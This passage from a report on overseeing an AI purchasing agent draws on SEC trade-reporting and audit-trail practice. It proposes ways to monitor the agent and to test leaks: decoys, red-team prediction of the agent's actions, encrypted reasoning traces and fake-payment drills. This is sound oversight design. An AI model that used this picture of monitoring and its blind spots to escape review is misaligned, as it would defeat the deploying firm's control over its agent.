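Requiring two of three holders to open the record is better on both counts than relying on a single holder. The advantage ends once they open it, because anyone who reads the record can then pass it on.

### Publishing trades late or with less detail

Financial regulators have long experience of releasing sensitive trades without ruining the trader. US rules treat shares, bonds and fund holdings differently:

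| What happened | What the public sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Someone traded shares | The price and size, without the trader's name | Within seconds |
| Someone traded corporate bonds | The price, without the name; for a very large trade, only that it was above a cap, such as 5 million dollars | Within minutes, with the exact size months later |
| A large fund manager held shares | The manager's name and holdings at the end of the quarter | Up to 45 days after the quarter ends |

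The public either gets prices quickly without traders' names or gets the names after a delay. The bond market also hides the size of a trade, because a dealer who has just bought a large block usually has to resell it, and rivals who knew how much the dealer had to sell could push the price down first.

A delay has to last until the whole plan is finished, which may take more than one trade. A manager who buys on the first day of a quarter can keep the holding private for about 135 days, but if buying everything takes six months, the manager has to disclose the holding while still buying. The firm has the same problem every month, because a seller can use August's filter price when bargaining in September. The firm shouldn't publish a price until it has stopped buying on similar terms.

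### A record that only regulators can read

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders in US stocks and listed options, and it works on a scale that agent logs may reach. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), older systems gave investigators scattered records. The main one, known as "blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so it can't show an order that a trader placed and cancelled to mislead others.

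The Consolidated Audit Trail records where each order began, every broker or exchange that handled it, any changes, and whether it was executed or cancelled. Each firm reports its own part, and the operator, a subsidiary of the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, links the parts into one history. Brokers have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, so few of the orders in the database are still waiting to execute. The delay protects live orders, but a rival with access to the database could still learn a great deal about a trader's strategy from past orders.

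Regulatory staff at the SEC and the exchanges may query the database only for surveillance and regulation. The rules exclude commercial use and private lawsuits, though an exchange may use the data it reported itself. Access depends on the user's role, and the system logs what users do. Exchanges must also keep the data from unauthorised staff. Many people are still authorised. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the system has to support at least 3,000 simultaneous users.

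#### The dispute over privacy

The original plan would have put investors' names and social security numbers in the CAT. The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names, addresses and years of birth in February 2025. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already held.

Each customer still has a code that links their trades across brokers. A regulator who wants the name behind a code has to ask a broker for it, so a thief who copied the database wouldn't get the names. But someone who knew the time, price and size of one trade might find the customer's code and then read their other trades. The American Securities Association, an industry group, wants the SEC to abolish the codes.

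Taking personal data out of one system can also move it into a less secure one. Regulators now rely on the blue-sheet system for names, and one industry commenter told the SEC that a single reply there could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. An agent's deployer could make the same mistake by removing the price ceiling from a well-protected log and then emailing the ceiling to auditors whenever they ask.

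Critics worry about the authorised readers as well as thieves. One commenter argued that collecting the personal data violated the constitutional right to privacy. The SEC asked the public how to stop a regulator from using the CAT to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus", and whether AI could help detect such misuse.

#### The dispute over cost

In 2016, the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges approved budgets of over $248 million for 2025 and, after cuts, about $156 million for 2026. Much of the overrun comes from volume. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. On those figures, the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 under the original plan to about $1.60 under the 2025 budget, but the total cost still rose more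 than fourfold. A deployer that plans to log everything its agents do should expect its total cost to rise in the same way as the agents do more.

Exchanges and brokers have also disputed who should pay for the CAT. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that a federal appeals court threw out the funding rules in July 2025, mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. A temporary replacement splits the cost of each trade evenly between an exchange or other self-regulatory body and the brokers for the buyer and the seller. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, blames flaws in the CAT's funding and governance for its insular decision-making and cost overruns, and asks the SEC to pay for it from the agency's own budget.

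On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, and funding it with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) puts the saving at more than 100 million dollars a year. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same data. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

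The proposal would put one body in charge but might not reduce the number of readers. Nasdaq and Cboe, which run several of the exchanges, have asked for equal access to the data. Who owns a record and who can read it are separate decisions, and the firm should make both when it signs up with a deployer.

### What the law gives overseers now

If the buying agent traded shares through a US broker, the broker would report the agent's orders to the CAT. The CAT doesn't cover the swap of ether for dollar tokens, and no comparable system covers a purchasing agent's messages or reasoning.

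The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The companies that provide and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and providers must give regulators access on a reasoned request. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a company that depends on the logs should check which date applies to its system. Buying air filters isn't a listed use, and the firm probably can't use the Act to demand its agent's logs.

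Since 2023, leading AI companies in the United States have made voluntary commitments to the White House that include testing by outsiders. These safety testers may never look at an individual customer's purchases, so the firm shouldn't count on them to find out why its agent overpaid.

The contract with the deployer therefore matters more to the firm than either of these. It should specify which records the firm can export, how long the deployer keeps them, and which roles can read them. It should also entitle the firm to a list of everyone who has read them.

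### Overseers who leak

People with legitimate access are often careless with it. The SEC's Office of Inspector General found that, over four years, an enforcement attorney had sent more than 500 emails containing nonpublic information to and from a personal account. Some of the emails identified whistleblowers. The attorney had taken more than a dozen training courses, and managers or colleagues had counselled him on the rules at least five times. More training probably wouldn't have helped, but software that blocked the emails might have.

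Another employee opened an active case at home, without permission, to show her adult son that it existed. She left the room, and he later posted a screenshot on X. Randall notes that the case was in the SEC's case-management system, not the CAT. The American Securities Association still cites the incident as a warning about the CAT, and the comparison is fair in one respect, because no access control can stop an authorised reader from showing someone a screen.

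Overseers also give access to readers nobody approved. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) found that an attorney had secretly recorded an interview with a whistleblower and run the recording through an unauthorised AI transcription service. An auditor who pastes the buying agent's trace into a chatbot for a summary similarly discloses the agent's price ceiling to the chatbot's provider.

Conflicts of interest are harder to see from outside. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *An SEC Financial Economist failed to preclear personal securities transactions* (2025) describes an investigation of an employee whose trades included a cryptocurrency-related stock that SEC staff may not hold. Investigators also examined whether he had used nonpublic information. The SEC requires staff to clear their trades in advance, and a firm could similarly ask anyone who sees pending swaps to declare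 what tokens they own.

Software can also give the wrong overseers access. LexBlog describes how misconfigured SEC databases let enforcement staff open material reserved for colleagues who help decide the same cases. To find out who had read it, the SEC interviewed more than 250 people and analysed over 25 million rows of access logs. The review was expensive, but it would have been nearly impossible without the logs.

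#### How many readers are too many

If each of n readers leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each of 30 readers has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 26%. With five readers, it is about 5%. With 3,000 readers, it is 95% even if each has only a one in a thousand chance of leaking. Real leaks aren't independent, since a single break-in can expose everything the readers share, and that risk adds to these figures.

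The cost of a leak depends on the item. A leaked swap costs the firm at most 176 dollars at a 1% price tolerance. If the 1% is each reader's chance of leaking over a year, one more reader adds an expected cost of up to 1.76 dollars. A leaked ceiling could raise the price from 8.80 to 9.50 dollars, and the firm would then pay an extra 1,400 dollars a month, or 16,800 a year. In that case, one more reader adds an expected cost of up to 168 dollars.

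But an extra reader might stop a payment of $17,600 to the wrong account. A second person checking swaps is worth having if they have at least a one in 10,000 chance of stopping such a payment in a year. A second person who knows the ceiling would need a chance of about one in 100. These figures leave out wages, but they support sharing pending swaps fairly freely and strictly limiting who knows the ceiling.

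### The case for many more readers

Security researchers have a good argument for making the channel public instead. Hall and colleagues describe the "many eyes" theory, that enough people looking at a system will find its faults. A small group of overseers can share a blind spot. Overseers paid by the company they are checking have a reason to be lenient, and outsiders can't tell whether they were without seeing the evidence.

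Researchers who find a flaw in a system normally tell its developer privately first and publish later. Hall and colleagues report a widely held view in the field that flaws should eventually be published and that doing so generally improves security. But a flaw has little value to an attacker once it is repaired. A firm can't repair a price ceiling in the same way, so it has to keep the ceiling secret for as long as it uses it.

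Chan and colleagues compare oversight of agents with the audits and reports that shareholders use to watch managers. Shareholders get audited accounts without seeing the company's bids in advance, and few people think this makes the accounts useless. A deployer could likewise publish its monitoring method, its test results, the number of people with access and the reasons they gave for using it. The SEC has asked whether to publish such figures for the CAT. These disclosures would let outsiders judge the overseers without revealing any live plan.

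### Testing whether the channel leaks

Hall and colleagues say that security engineers write down what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions, and what it doesn't protect against. The firm could write, for example, "Sellers can't learn the ceiling from anything we store. We don't protect it from the deployer's administrators." The firm can then test the protections it claims and see which risks it has chosen to take.

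#### Planted decoys

The firm creates a dummy purchase whose record contains a web address that appears nowhere else. If the address is visited, the record has been opened, though not necessarily by an adversary. Some security software follows links automatically, so the firm should first check whether its own systems do this.

To find out who leaked, the firm can give each reader a slightly different copy. Five details with two versions each make 32 combinations, enough to tell 30 readers apart. Two readers who compared their copies would notice the differences, though, and could remove them. The firm should also keep the decoys out of real purchases, because approval software that read a false ceiling of 9.20 would refuse a good offer at 9.30.

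Untouched decoys don't prove that a channel is secure. If the firm plants 100 decoys and nobody touches any, the true leak rate could still be about 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce no hits about one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 untouched decoys. Decoy web addresses also can't detect a leaker who reads and remembers the material without visiting them.

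#### Exposed and confined routes

The firm can also send some swaps through the public mempool and others through a private channel, choosing at random, and compare what each received with the price quoted when the agent decided to trade. Let σ be the typical variation in the result from ordinary price movements and δ the difference the firm wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of swaps needed on each route is about

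15.7 × σ² / δ².

If σ is 40 dollars and δ is 20, the firm needs 63 swaps on each route. At one swap a month, the test would take more than ten years. If the difference is real, worse prices on the public route would also cost the firm about 1,260 dollars. A deployer with hundreds of customers could finish in weeks by pooling their results. Smaller test swaps wouldn't help, because in the example pool it isn't profitable to attack a swap of less than about 9,000 dollars, so a leaky channel would look safe.

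#### Predicting the next action

In a third test, the firm hires a red team to play the adversary and gives it everything a seller or a searcher could see, including the agent's messages, past payments and reply times. Before each action, the red team writes down a probability for each thing the agent might do next. A second team does the same knowing only how often each action happens.

The firm then takes the action that really occurred. If the red team had given it probability q and the second team b, the outsiders' view was worth

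log₂(q / b) bits.

For example, if there are ten equally likely days for the swap, b is 0.1. A red team that gives the right day a probability of 0.4 has gained two bits, which is equivalent to narrowing the ten days to two and a half. An average near zero over many actions means this team learned nothing useful. A cleverer team might still do better, so the firm should repeat the test when it changes its model or attackers get better models.

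An overseer should take the same test using the overseer's records and score much higher. If both do badly, the agent is hidden from everybody. If both do well, the firm is in the position the two-observer result describes, where the overseer sees nothing that the adversary doesn't.

#### Whether anyone acts on it

A confined channel is no use if nobody reads it. Chan and colleagues warn that information doesn't reduce risk without a process for acting on it, and that delays could be harmful. The firm should occasionally insert a fake payment to an unapproved account, block the money at the last step, and time how long it takes someone to object. If the objection comes after the payment would have gone through, the firm should fix the delay before adding more readers.

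### The decisions for the buying agent

The reasoning trace is the hardest item to assign to a channel, because it mixes facts that are sensitive for seconds with facts that are sensitive for months. The safest approach is to have a program read the whole trace and people read only what the program flags, with the full text encrypted under a split key for investigations. Outside testers should see how the checks in the approval rules work, but the amount above which a person reviews a payment should stay private.

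| What the agent discloses | Who reads it before the action | Who reads it afterwards | Means | When outsiders may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purchase | The manager who can veto it: seller, quantity, total | The auditor | Access-controlled log, with a commitment made beforehand | When the firm no longer buys on similar terms |
| Pending swap | The checking service, in full | The auditor | Checked before sending, then a private channel | After it executes, when it is on the blockchain anyway |
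| Price ceiling | The approval software | The auditor, as a yes or no | Zero-knowledge proof, or a check by the software | Not while a similar ceiling is in use |
| Reasoning trace | A monitoring program | The manager, for flagged passages; an investigator, in full | Trusted hardware if the deployer offers it; split key for storage | Never in full |
| Pages to read next | The checking service | The auditor | Access-controlled log | When the agent no longer uses those sites |
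| Date drawn for the swap | The checking service | The auditor | Commitment published before the draw takes effect | After the swap |
| Log of past purchases | Nobody needs it | The auditor, in full; the finance director, as quarterly totals | Access-controlled log and aggregates | When the prices are no use in bargaining |
| Approval rules | Testers under contract | The same testers, after each change | Private report first, publication after repairs | After repairs, without the review threshold |
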